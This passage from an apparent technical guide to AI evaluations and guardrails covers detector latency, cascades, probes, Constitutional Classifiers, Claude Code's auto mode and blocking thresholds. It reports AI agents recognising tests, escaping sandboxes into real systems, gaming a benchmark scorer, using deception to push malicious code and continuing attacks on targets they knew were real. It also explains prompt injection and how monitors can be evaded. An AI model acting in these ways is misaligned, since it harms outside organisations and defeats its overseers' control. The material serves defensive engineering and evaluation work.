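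As with the leak detector, the correction fixes only the average. A guardrail using the same judge would block all 48 answers it flagged, including about 18 correct ones. Known error rates can't undo a wrong block, but they can help a team choose a threshold or decide when to ask for a second opinion.

### Cases that no longer match the traffic

Adding cases shrinks the margin of error, but it doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. If the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the answer key, the grader will mark correct answers wrong. If a tenth of the cases have leaked into the model's training data and the model passes all of those, a true pass rate of 85% will be measured as 86.5%, an error of 1.5 points when the team was trying to detect a 2-point change.

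A mismatch with live traffic can be much larger. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that results support statistical predictions about tasks from the same set, but it is unclear how far they carry over to other contexts. In the shop's leak test, the assistant leaked data in 20% of the attempts to get another customer's data and in none of the 300 ordinary conversations. If 1% of real chats are such attempts, those attempts would cause leaks in about 0.2% of all chats.

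Ordinary chats could still cause more leaks than that. Finding no leaks in 300 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, and ordinary chats make up 99% of the traffic. The team therefore needs to test more ordinary conversations to find out how often the live assistant leaks. It can also score a sample of real traffic to check its assumption about the mix of ordinary chats and attacks.

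### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often recognise evaluations. The benchmark measures how reliably models do this and how recognisable each evaluation is, so a team can use it to check its own tests.

Work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, shows that a realistic test can quickly go out of date, or at least that the result depends heavily on the setup. At the start of April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly and colleagues, 2026) described a test setup that produced realistic transcripts. None of the tested models could reliably tell them from real deployment data. Later that month, AISI reported on tests of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, in which all the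 models it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from deployment data when prompted. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI said it couldn't rule out that awareness of the test had affected their behaviour.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and noticing one may not change what it does. To check for a change in behaviour, a team can remove the clues and run the cases again. In the shop's test, the clues might be customers called Jane Doe or order numbers like 12345. If the leak rate rises when the names and numbers look real, the original test underestimated it. The team can also have a judge search the transcripts for places where the model says it suspects a test, though a model may suspect one without writing it down.

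Agents can explore their surroundings, so it is hard to remove clues from their tests. In April 2026, AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment for running untrusted programs). Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

The opposite mistake, in which an agent takes a real system for part of the exercise, is more dangerous because the agent may follow the exercise's instructions and attack that system.

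### Tests that reached real systems

If the shop's test copy were still connected to the real email server, the model could send real messages to real people during the 500 invented conversations. When a model has tools, testing it can have effects outside the test, and in the summer of 2026 three organisations disclosed evaluations in which this happened.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that around 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved. They found a way to cheat on the benchmark within four hours, then spent days trying to trick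 its scorer into accepting the cheats. According to METR's figures, reproduced in Spanish in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised forum, and 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its cybersecurity runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 identified its targets as real and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but dismissed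 it. A newer research model stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That would be a negligible failure rate on a benchmark, but a low average doesn't help the three organisations affected. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic didn't find them until July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by the time of its report hadn't noticed anything.

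AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used deception to win approval, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

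Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The usual margin of error would be misleading for these rates because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and some agents found and used accounts and other material that earlier ones had left behind. AISI also says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

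### Guardrails for the test itself

The three cases had different causes, but Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that they shared a lack of monitoring: "You just don’t test without monitoring." AISI's general security monitoring did catch its incident, but only after the agents had acted, and AISI contained it within about an hour of the alert. AISI says purpose-built monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and is now adding it along with tighter network controls.

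*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a guardrail that Anthropic has built for its test environments, a classifier that flags a model aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. False alarms do much less harm in testing than in front of customers because the team can usually repeat the run, so it makes sense to set such a guardrail to stop runs on fairly weak evidence.

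A guardrail of this kind is one layer among several. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers who run models with reduced cyber safeguards to run tests without internet access by default, and to verify before every evaluation that access is blocked. Prompts should state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), which may turn out to be false. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. A badly written test case can therefore cause harm as well as a wrong score. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules.

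These protections can affect what the test measures. Without internet access, a test may understate what an attacker could do with the same model, and Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk. One alternative is to simulate the outside world, as Anthropic has done in follow-up experiments. A second language model produces the result of every tool call, so the agent can attack only invented systems, but the agent may also find it easier to recognise the test. Where testers use a guardrail, they should report the runs it stopped as a separate outcome. Counting those runs as failures would make the model look less capable than it is, and leaving them out would hide the behaviour that testers most need to know about.

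## Building a guardrail that decides in time

A guardrail's position determines how long a customer can reasonably wait for it and what information it can use.

### Four places for a check

Suppose a customer writes to the shop, "My parcel never arrived. Can you put the money back on my card?" The assistant looks up the order, opens the courier's tracking page, calls the refund tool and writes a reply.

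A check on the incoming message can use the message, the earlier turns and the account details. It suits requests that the assistant should always refuse, such as one for ransomware. It can do little with the refund request, because nothing in the message shows whether the parcel arrived. The check can add almost no delay if it starts at the same time as the model and the guardrail holds the reply until the check finishes. If the check takes 300 milliseconds (ms) and the model needs 400 ms to produce its first word, the customer waits no longer than before. The shop wastes some computing when the check blocks a request, and it has to make sure that the check finishes before the assistant uses any tool that changes something.

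Neither the shop nor the customer wrote the tracking page. Somebody could hide an instruction in it, such as "refund £500 to the following account", and the model might follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A check between the tool and the model can inspect the page's text before it reaches the model, but the check runs on every retrieval, so an assistant that opens ten pages one after another is delayed ten times.

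Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check of this kind on files, web pages and command output. If some text resembles an attempt to hijack the agent, the check adds a warning and still passes the text on. The text does no harm unless the agent acts on it, and blocking it would stop an agent from reading, say, a security report that quotes an attack. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 307 false alarms in tests of a guard model for agents' tool calls. In 79 of them, the surrounding text was suspicious but the agent had handled it safely.

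A check that runs just before the refund tool can compare the proposed amount, the card and the conversation history with the order. This is the last point at which stopping the assistant prevents the payment. A longer delay is tolerable here than before the first word of a short answer, because a task with several tool calls is slow anyway. StepGuard took 600 ms per call on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. At 4.22 calls per task, that came to 2.53 seconds, or 7.24% of the total task time.

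A check on the reply can use everything available so far, including the request and the order record, but it is difficult because the reply may be unfinished when the check runs.

### Holding the reply or checking it as it streams

Chat windows usually show a reply while the model is still writing it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At 100 tokens a second, a 300-token reply takes three seconds to write. A guardrail that holds the whole reply delays the first word by those three seconds plus the time for the check. If it instead stays 20 tokens behind the model, the delay is 0.2 seconds plus the time for one check. After that, the customer will hardly notice the lag, because people read more slowly than the model writes.

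How much text a guardrail has to hold back depends on the length of the violation. A phone number is only a few tokens long, so a guardrail that releases each token at once will show most of the number before its detector can recognise it. Deleting the digits from the screen afterwards doesn't help if the customer has already read them. The shop can instead hold back any run of digits until it ends and compare it with the account before releasing it, while releasing the rest of the text immediately. Instructions for making a weapon run to many paragraphs, so stopping halfway still withholds the rest. Some rules can only be enforced on the complete reply, such as the rule that any refund amount must come with its deadline.

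Streaming makes detection harder because the detector has to judge a reply before it is complete. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained a classifier at Anthropic to do this. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the stream if the estimate passes a threshold.

A detector that scores every token also has many chances to cut off a harmless reply, because a single score above the threshold is enough to end it. If each harmless token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, the detector would cut off about one in 200 harmless replies of 500 tokens. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would differ.

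### Detectors from cheap to expensive

Pattern and schema checks need the least compute and run on an ordinary processor, but they can't evaluate what a sentence means. A pattern describes the form of a text, such as sixteen digits in groups of four. The last digit of a card number is a checksum, so a rule that also tests the checksum rejects nine in ten random digit strings. A schema lists the fields that a tool call must have and the values they may take, such as a refund no larger than the order total.

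Probes take almost as little computation for a company that runs its own model. A probe is a small formula applied to activations the model has already computed, so it doesn't have to process the text again.

A small classifier reads the text again. It is typically a language model with one to eight billion parameters, trained to output a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". A reasoning judge writes out an argument before it gives the label.

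The AI Evals FAQ allows guardrails a few milliseconds, which is enough for patterns and probes, but language-model detectors take much longer. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed several of these detectors on the same task, judging a user's request and a model's reply. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) timed some of the same models on one H100, a data-centre GPU. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports the delay from stacking several checks around a company chatbot. In the table, "8B" means eight billion parameters.

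| Detector | Task | Time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B: label only | Judge a request and reply | 29 ms | Liu and colleagues, eight inputs at a time, GPU not stated |
| RealGuard, 1B to 8B: hidden reasoning | Same | 27 to 57 ms | Same |
| GuardReasoner, 1B to 8B: written reasoning | Same | 425 to 792 ms | Same |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B: label only | Same | 111 ms | Sai and colleagues, one H100 |
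| CoLaGuard, 8B: hidden reasoning | Same | 342 ms | Same |
| GuardReasoner, 8B: written reasoning | Same | 4,408 ms | Same |
| StepGuard, 4B: written reasoning | Judge one tool call | 600 ms | Zheng and colleagues, GPU not stated for the timing |
| Content, jailbreak and topic checks together | Guard a chatbot's question and answer | 530 ms added | NVIDIA, hardware not stated |

None of the language models in the table would meet a limit of a few milliseconds. Those that give only a label take between 30 and 100 ms, and those that write out their reasoning take from about half a second to several seconds.

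Most of the difference comes from how many tokens the detector writes. In measurements by Liu and colleagues, GuardReasoner-8B produced 285 tokens in 792 ms, or 2.8 ms per token, while RealGuard-8B, which is the same size, produced about 15. RealGuard-8B reasons by feeding its internal state back into itself instead of writing words, and it stops when another step seems unnecessary, on average after fewer than two steps. StepGuard took 600 ms to produce 196 tokens, again about 3 ms each. Output length is therefore the first thing to examine when a team wants a faster detector.

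The two sets of timings differ by a factor of four to six for models with the same name. The GuardReasoner in the paper by Sai and colleagues had skipped a final stage of training, but its outputs were about as long, so the skipped training doesn't explain the gap. Liu and colleagues report "wall-clock time per input" for batches of eight, but don't make clear whether they divided the batch's time by eight. If they did, each customer would have waited for the whole batch to finish, which for RealGuard-8B means about 455 ms instead of 57 ms. A team should time a detector on its own hardware, with single requests arriving as they would in use.

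The reasoning may also add little accuracy on this task. Liu and colleagues measure accuracy by F1, which combines precision and recall into a score out of 100. RealGuard-8B averaged 84.9 and GuardReasoner-8B 84.0, but Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a classifier that gives labels without reasoning, reached 84.5 in 64 ms on the looser of its two settings. Older classifiers did worse, and Sai and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 scored about eight points below the reasoning models.

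A judge can also output its label first and an explanation afterwards. ThinkGuard-8B takes 38 ms to produce the label and another 1.45 seconds to produce the explanation, which a reviewer can request later. Its average F1 was only 78.6, and an explanation written after the label can't make the label more accurate. RealGuard does its hidden reasoning before the label, and a separate model writes an explanation on request in about a quarter of a second.

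NVIDIA measured how much stacked guardrails slowed a chatbot that used Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about a company. Over 215 test interactions, the mean response time was 0.91 seconds without guardrails, 1.29 with a content check on both the question and the answer, 1.36 with a jailbreak detector as well, and 1.44 with a topic check on top. The total increase of 0.53 seconds is 58% of the original response time. The increase was larger for slow responses, as the time within which 95% of responses finished rose from 0.97 to 1.66 seconds. NVIDIA concludes that the first layer adds the most delay and later ones add little, but it added the layers in only one order, and the first layer contained two calls to an 8B model.

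### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, are the best-documented case of a developer reducing the computation a live guardrail needs. They are named after a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted content written in ordinary language. Anthropic uses a language model to generate training examples from this list, so it can change what the classifiers block by editing the list and retraining them.

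The system that Sharma and colleagues described in 2025 used one classifier to check the request and another to check the reply token by token, without the request as input. Together they added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. A classifier can run alongside the model, so this figure doesn't measure delay, but the company still has to pay for the extra hardware.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, addresses the weakness of judging a reply by itself. "Mix the two, wait ten minutes and keep the windows open" could be about wallpaper paste or something toxic, depending on the question. The paper's new "exchange classifier" first assesses the request alone. It then assesses the request together with the growing reply, one batch of tokens at a time, reusing its earlier computations. It used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers because a larger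 model now had to process the reply.

To reduce computation, the researchers built a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens exchanges first and passes only suspicious ones to the more accurate classifier, which needs more computation. The lightweight classifier never refuses anything itself, so its false alarms use extra computing time but don't block any answers. The researchers can therefore set it to flag generously. However, a harmful exchange that it fails to flag never reaches the more accurate classifier.

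In the paper's cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the first costs 1 unit per exchange and the second costs 3, the average cost is

1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units,

compared with 3 units for running the second on everything. The first classifier accounts for 1/1.3 of that, or 77%, which is the share that the paper reports. Halving the price of the expensive classifier would only lower the total to 1.15 units, whereas halving the price of the cheap one would lower it to 0.8. Any further saving had to come mainly from the screening stage, and there the researchers put a probe.

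### How the probe works

At each token, the probe multiplies each activation from every layer of the model by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the text resembles harmful exchanges, and the sigmoid function turns the total into a probability. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

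One token can produce a stray high score, so during training the researchers averaged the totals over the last 16 tokens. Suppose 15 tokens have a total of −4, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 2%, and one has a total of +8, or 99.97%. Without averaging, that one token would stop the reply. The average is (15 × (−4) + 8)/16 = −3.25, a probability of about 4%, so the reply continues. Averaging slightly delays the detection of real harm. If the totals switched from −4 to +3 and stayed there, the average would turn positive only at the tenth token after the change. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

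Training was also difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared beginning. The researchers instead gave each position more weight the more harmful the probe already scored it. With their settings, a position with a smoothed total of +2 gets about 400 times the weight of one at −4, so the probe incurs little penalty for scoring the beginning as harmless in an exchange that later becomes harmful. In an exchange that stays harmless, the same weighting concentrates the penalty on confident false alarms.

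In tests on about 7,000 recorded attempts to extract harmful information, the probe alone let through only slightly more than a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more ordinary scientific requests, which matters less in a screening stage. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, and a weighted average of their scores worked better than either alone. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did nearly as well.

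In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the Haiku classifier. The final score for those exchanges weights the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. Since the probe takes almost no compute, the average compute in the units above is 0.055 × 3 = 0.165, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 1.3. The paper also reports an eightfold reduction. In a trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the exchanges it received.

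The paper's headline figure is a 40-fold cut in compute relative to its own exchange classifier. If the older pair's compute is set at 100, the exchange classifier used 150, the first cascade 27.8 and the final system 3.5, so the saving relative to the older pair is about 29-fold. A factor of three comes from building the expensive classifier on a newer, more efficient model. Testers trying to break the systems found two serious vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier over 226,000 queries, five in the first cascade over 569,000, and one in the final system over 198,000. These counts are too small to rank the systems, but they give no sign that the savings weakened the protection.

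A cascade reduces the average delay but not the longest one. If the shop screened every reply with a 30 ms classifier and sent 10% of them to a 600 ms judge, the average delay would be 90 ms, but one customer in ten would wait 630 ms. A team that promises a maximum delay has to plan for the replies that go through both stages.

### Claude Code's auto mode

By default, Claude Code asks the programmer before it edits files or runs commands, and Anthropic found that users approve 93% of these requests. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead.

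Actions that can't change anything, such as reading files and searching text, skip the classifier, as do actions the user has allowed in advance. But when auto mode starts, it cancels any user permissions that would let the agent run arbitrary code, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would bypass the check. Edits to files inside the project also skip the classifier, since the programmer can review and reverse them with version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes to files outside the project.

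The classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Anthropic leaves out the explanations because the agent might talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved the action. It leaves out tool output because hostile instructions usually enter there.

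This makes some cases harder to judge. In one incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier would see the request and the delete command with its job number, but it couldn't tell whether the agent had found the number in a search or made it up. Anthropic's rules treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised, so the classifier should block the deletion. When Anthropic also included the explanations and tool output, the classifier did worse on a set of actions where the agent had overstepped. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

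The classifier is a cascade that uses one model for both stages. In the first stage, the model decides whether to block an action by answering yes or no in a single token. Its instructions are to block if in doubt. If it answers yes, it reads the same input again, but the final instruction now asks it to reason carefully before deciding. The system can reuse nearly all the processing from the first stage because only that instruction has changed. The second stage clears most of the first stage's false alarms but also lets through a few dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged.

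When the classifier blocks an action, the system tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. A false alarm then usually leads to one retry instead of a failed task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running unattended, the system ends the process instead.

An agent can also delegate part of its work to a second agent, which then gets its instructions from the first agent instead of the user. The classifier monitoring the second agent would treat everything in those instructions as authorised by the user. Auto mode therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while the user's actual request is still available for comparison. It also checks the second agent's actions when the work comes back, in case something that agent read had hijacked it. If this check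 finds a problem, auto mode adds a warning to the results but doesn't discard them.

### What to do after a flag

A guardrail can respond in several ways, such as returning an error to the agent. These responses differ in how much delay they add and which cases they suit.

| Action | Added delay after the flag | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Almost none | Replies with nothing worth saving | A false alarm leaves the user with no answer |
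| Redact | Almost none | Violations that the detector can locate, such as a phone number | It can't help if the whole reply is the problem |
| Regenerate | Another reply and another check | Occasional slips by the model | Each new draft is another chance for a miss |
| Fall back | A reply from another model | Requests that are dangerous only with a very capable model | The user may get a worse answer |
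| Ask a person | Minutes or hours | Rare actions with serious consequences | People approve by habit if asked too often |

Redaction is safer in a reply than in a tool call. A customer can see that a phone number is missing from a sentence, but a tool will run with whatever values remain. If a guardrail removed the "only orders from this customer" condition from a deletion command, the command could delete other customers' orders too. Blocking the faulty call and letting the assistant propose a new one avoids this.

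Regenerating flagged drafts lets more violations through than blocking them does. Suppose a customer asks a question for which half of the assistant's drafts leak someone else's data. The shop's detector misses 10% of leaks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless drafts. If the guardrail blocks a flagged draft without retrying, a leak gets through 5% of the time. If it regenerates until a draft passes, the chance that the passing draft contains a leak is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.475), or 9.5%. A limit on retries keeps the figure closer to 5%, and auto mode's limit on repeated blocks serves a similar purpose.

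The team also has to decide how much to explain to an agent when the guardrail blocks one of its actions. Auto mode gives the agent the reason, while StepGuard sends general feedback that leaves out its reasoning. A reason helps a well-meaning agent find an acceptable alternative, but it also shows a hijacked agent what to avoid next time.

A fallback needs a component that can send the same conversation to either of two models. If the detector flags the request before the reply starts, that component sends the conversation to the less capable model, and the user waits for the check and then for an ordinary reply. If the flag comes partway through a reply, the guardrail has to stop the stream, remove the unfinished text and start again with the other model. It should pass on a record of any tool calls that already ran, so that the second model doesn't repeat an action such as issuing a refund,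 but leave out the unfinished text, which the second model may otherwise continue. The guardrail should tell the user that another model answered, since an unexplained drop in quality looks like a fault.

This works for Claude Fable 5 because the Opus model that takes over is less useful for the misuse the classifiers are meant to prevent. It would not reduce the shop's leaks, because a weaker model with access to the same customer database can leak just as much.

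Asking a person makes sense when the decision depends on something outside the conversation, such as whether a manager has agreed to a large refund. But this works less well when requests are frequent. Claude Code users approve 93% of requests, and Anthropic says that people who see many of them stop reading carefully. A shop's staff will probably consider each refund properly if they are sent 20 a day, but they may not if they are sent 2,000.

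### When the check fails or times out

A check can also return no verdict, because its server is down or it has run out of time. A guardrail that then lets the reply or action through is said to fail open, and one that stops it fails closed.

A detector that is unavailable 0.1% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. During that time, a guardrail that fails closed takes the assistant out of service, and one that fails open lets every reply go out unchecked. Failing open on a timeout is particularly risky because a user may be able to get a harmful request through by causing the timeout, for example with a message too long for the detector to process in time.

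The time limit affects ordinary customers too. With all three kinds of check in place, 95% of the responses in NVIDIA's test finished within 1.66 seconds. If the shop had the same timings, set its limit at 1.66 seconds and failed closed, it would lose 5% of its replies, which is also the rate at which its leak detector wrongly flags harmless ones. Before setting a limit, a team should look at the slowest responses as well as the average.

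The choice can vary by action. If the tone checker is down, the shop can let replies through and score them later. If the refund check is down, it can hold the payment and tell the customer that confirmation will take longer. If the detector for other customers' data is down, the guardrail can disable account lookups while the assistant keeps answering questions about opening hours. If the compute-heavy stage of a cascade fails, the guardrail can rely on the lighter stage's verdict, which means more false alarms for a while but leaves most traffic unaffected. Auto mode fails closed in a similar situation, when an agent has reached the limit on blocks and nobody is there to decide.

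A guardrail can fail even when its detector flags harmful content in time. While testing an early version of their classifiers, Sharma and colleagues received a report that seemed to show a complete bypass. The output classifier had flagged the content correctly, but a bug in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the flag.

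## Setting the blocking threshold

The team has to choose the score at which a guardrail starts to block. If they can quantify how bad each kind of mistake is, they can find the threshold with a short calculation.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a particular request breaks the policy. Blocking a harmless request costs C_false, letting a violating one through costs C_miss, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the guardrail blocks, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, because the request is harmless with probability 1 − p. If it allows the request, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when p × C_miss exceeds (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to

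p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If both mistakes cost the same, the guardrail should block anything more likely than not to be a violation. Suppose a wrongly blocked reply costs the shop £2 in staff time and a leaked address costs £198 in compensation and lost custom. The threshold is then 2/(2 + 198), or 1%. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a wrong block, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A guardrail set there will block some requests that are 99.9% likely to be harmless. Even a perfect estimate of p wouldn't remove those wrong blocks, because they follow from the costs.

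The harm from a wrong block and the harm from a miss both depend on the alternatives available. If a fallback model answers blocked requests, a wrongly blocked user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. If that loss is a fifth of the harm from a refusal, the 0.1% threshold drops to 0.02%. The harm from a miss is what the answer adds to the harm the person could have done without it. If a free tool gives the same answer, a miss adds little harm and the threshold should be higher.

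A wrong block can also be worse than a miss. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, describes a guardrail for legal and compliance enquiries in Chinese. People ask, for example, whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime under a particular article, and the words alone can set off a detector. Before it was trained on such questions, one model flagged 85 of 238 harmless ones. Chen counts every error as 1 and adds a penalty of more than 1 for a wrong block, so a wrong block counts more than twice as much as a miss. Under the rule above, those weights would put the threshold above 67%. Chen uses them instead to choose how confident a lightweight detector must be for its verdict to stand without a second opinion.

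### Turning scores into probabilities

The rule needs a probability, and a detector's score may not be one. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often violations occur, so that, for example, about a tenth of the requests it scores at 10% are violations. Chen measures departures from this with the expected calibration error. This sorts predictions into 15 bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. A conventional classifier based on word frequencies had a calibration error of 13.11%, compared with 1.12% for Chen's trained model.

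Even the better figure is more than ten times a threshold of 0.1%, and an average over all bins is little guide to the requests near that threshold. Checking those requests directly takes a lot of labelling. If a calibrated detector scores 10,000 requests at 0.1%, about 10 should be violations, but the count could easily be 4 or 16 by chance.

A score also reflects the mix of cases in the training data. Suppose half the training examples were harmful, but only one in 10,000 live requests is. A score of 50% means the request looks equally typical of harmful and harmless cases, so its probability of being harmful in live traffic is still only one in 10,000. The team converts between scores and live probabilities using odds (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm). A live probability of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, about ten times the live average of 1 to 9,999. The average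 odds in the training data are 1 to 1, so the matching score has odds of about 10 to 1, or 91%. A team that set the threshold on the raw score to 0.1% would block far too many requests.

### When nobody can state the cost

The shop can estimate what a leak costs from past complaints. For help with a biological weapon, the cost of a miss is the damage from an attack multiplied by the chance that one more answer leads to an attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Suppose an attack would cost £10 billion and a wrong block costs £1. If the chance is one in a million, a miss costs £10,000 and the threshold is 0.01%. If it is one in 100 million, a miss costs £100 and the threshold is 1%. These thresholds differ by a factor of 100, and no developer has the data to choose between the two chances.

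The rule also assumes that people send the same requests wherever the threshold is, but attackers reword a request until its score falls below the threshold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives this as one reason for its safety margin, the band of probably benign requests that the classifiers block on purpose. Many jailbreaks are narrow and shift the boundary only slightly, so they unlock something inside the margin but not the dangerous material beyond it. A developer with determined attackers therefore has reason to set the threshold lower than the calculated value, though the calculation doesn't show how much lower.

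### Rare violations and misleading test scores

If 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05% blocks 90 of the harmful requests and about 500 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is 90/590, or 15%. A second detector with the same recall but a false positive rate of 0.38% blocks about 3,800 harmless requests, and its precision is about 2%. The table compares these detectors, A and B, with a third that catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones, first on a test set that is half harmful and then on the live traffic.

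| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 97% |
| False positive rate | 0.05% | 0.38% | 2% |
| Precision on the test set | 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.0% |
| Accuracy on the test set | 95.0% | 94.8% | 97.5% |
| F1 on the test set | 94.7 | 94.5 | 97.5 |
| Right blocks per million live requests | 90 | 90 | 97 |
| Wrong blocks per million live requests | 500 | 3,800 | 20,000 |
| Precision on live traffic | 15% | 2.3% | 0.5% |

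A and B are almost indistinguishable on the test set, but on live traffic B would wrongly block more than seven times as many people. C has the best accuracy and F1, but it would block 20,000 harmless requests to catch seven more harmful ones than A. Accuracy and F1 depend on the proportion of harmful cases, and here whoever built the test set chose that proportion. Measuring accuracy on live traffic doesn't help either, because a guardrail that never blocks anything is right 99.99% of the time, compared with 99.95% for A.

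Published test sets often contain a much higher share of violations than live traffic does. Of the 607 cases in Chen's main test, 61% are violations. The trained system wrongly blocked one case and missed six violations, for a precision of 99.7%. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 2% in traffic with one violation in 10,000.

A guardrail with low precision can still be worth using. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block, A prevents harm equivalent to 90,000 wrong blocks while making 500. C makes about 19,500 more wrong blocks than A and seven fewer misses, so it is better than A only if a miss is more than about 2,800 times as bad as a wrong block. For a catastrophic harm, a developer may not know whether a miss is 100 or 10,000 times as bad.

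### Fixing a refusal budget

Even if a team can't quantify the harm from a missed violation, it can usually say what share of harmless requests it is willing to block. It can fix that share in advance, set each candidate detector's threshold to block exactly that share, and compare how many violations each detector catches.

Suppose a team is willing to block 0.05% of harmless requests. It runs a detector over 100,000 harmless requests from its logs, sorts the scores, and sets the threshold at the 50th highest. It then runs the detector at that threshold on a separate set of harmful requests. If one detector catches 90% of them and another, with its threshold set the same way, catches 82%, the first is better for this team, regardless of their F1 scores. This method doesn't require an estimate of how common violations are. It also doesn't require calibrated scores, because only their order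 matters.

This method needs a large, clean sample of harmless requests. With 50 flags out of 100,000, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.036% to 0.064%. If one logged request in 10,000 is harmful, the sample also contains about ten violations, probably among the highest-scoring requests, so someone should read those requests and remove any violations before setting the threshold. A small benchmark can't confirm such a low rate. One model in Chen's comparison blocked none of the 238 harmless cases, but its true rate could still be as high as about 1.3%. A team needs about 6,000 harmless cases with no flags to show that the rate is below 0.05%.

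A team with a budget still has to weigh misses against wrong blocks, but the budget makes that judgment easier to discuss. Suppose doubling the budget from 0.05% to 0.1% would raise recall from 90% to 92%. Per million requests, that is 500 more wrong blocks for two more catches. A team that declines is treating a miss as less harmful than 250 wrong blocks, and its managers can debate that number.

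The budget should also limit wrong blocks for particular groups of users. If security staff send 0.5% of all requests and every wrong block falls on them, an overall wrong-block rate of 0.05% means that the guardrail wrongly blocks 10% of their requests.

### How errors add up over a session

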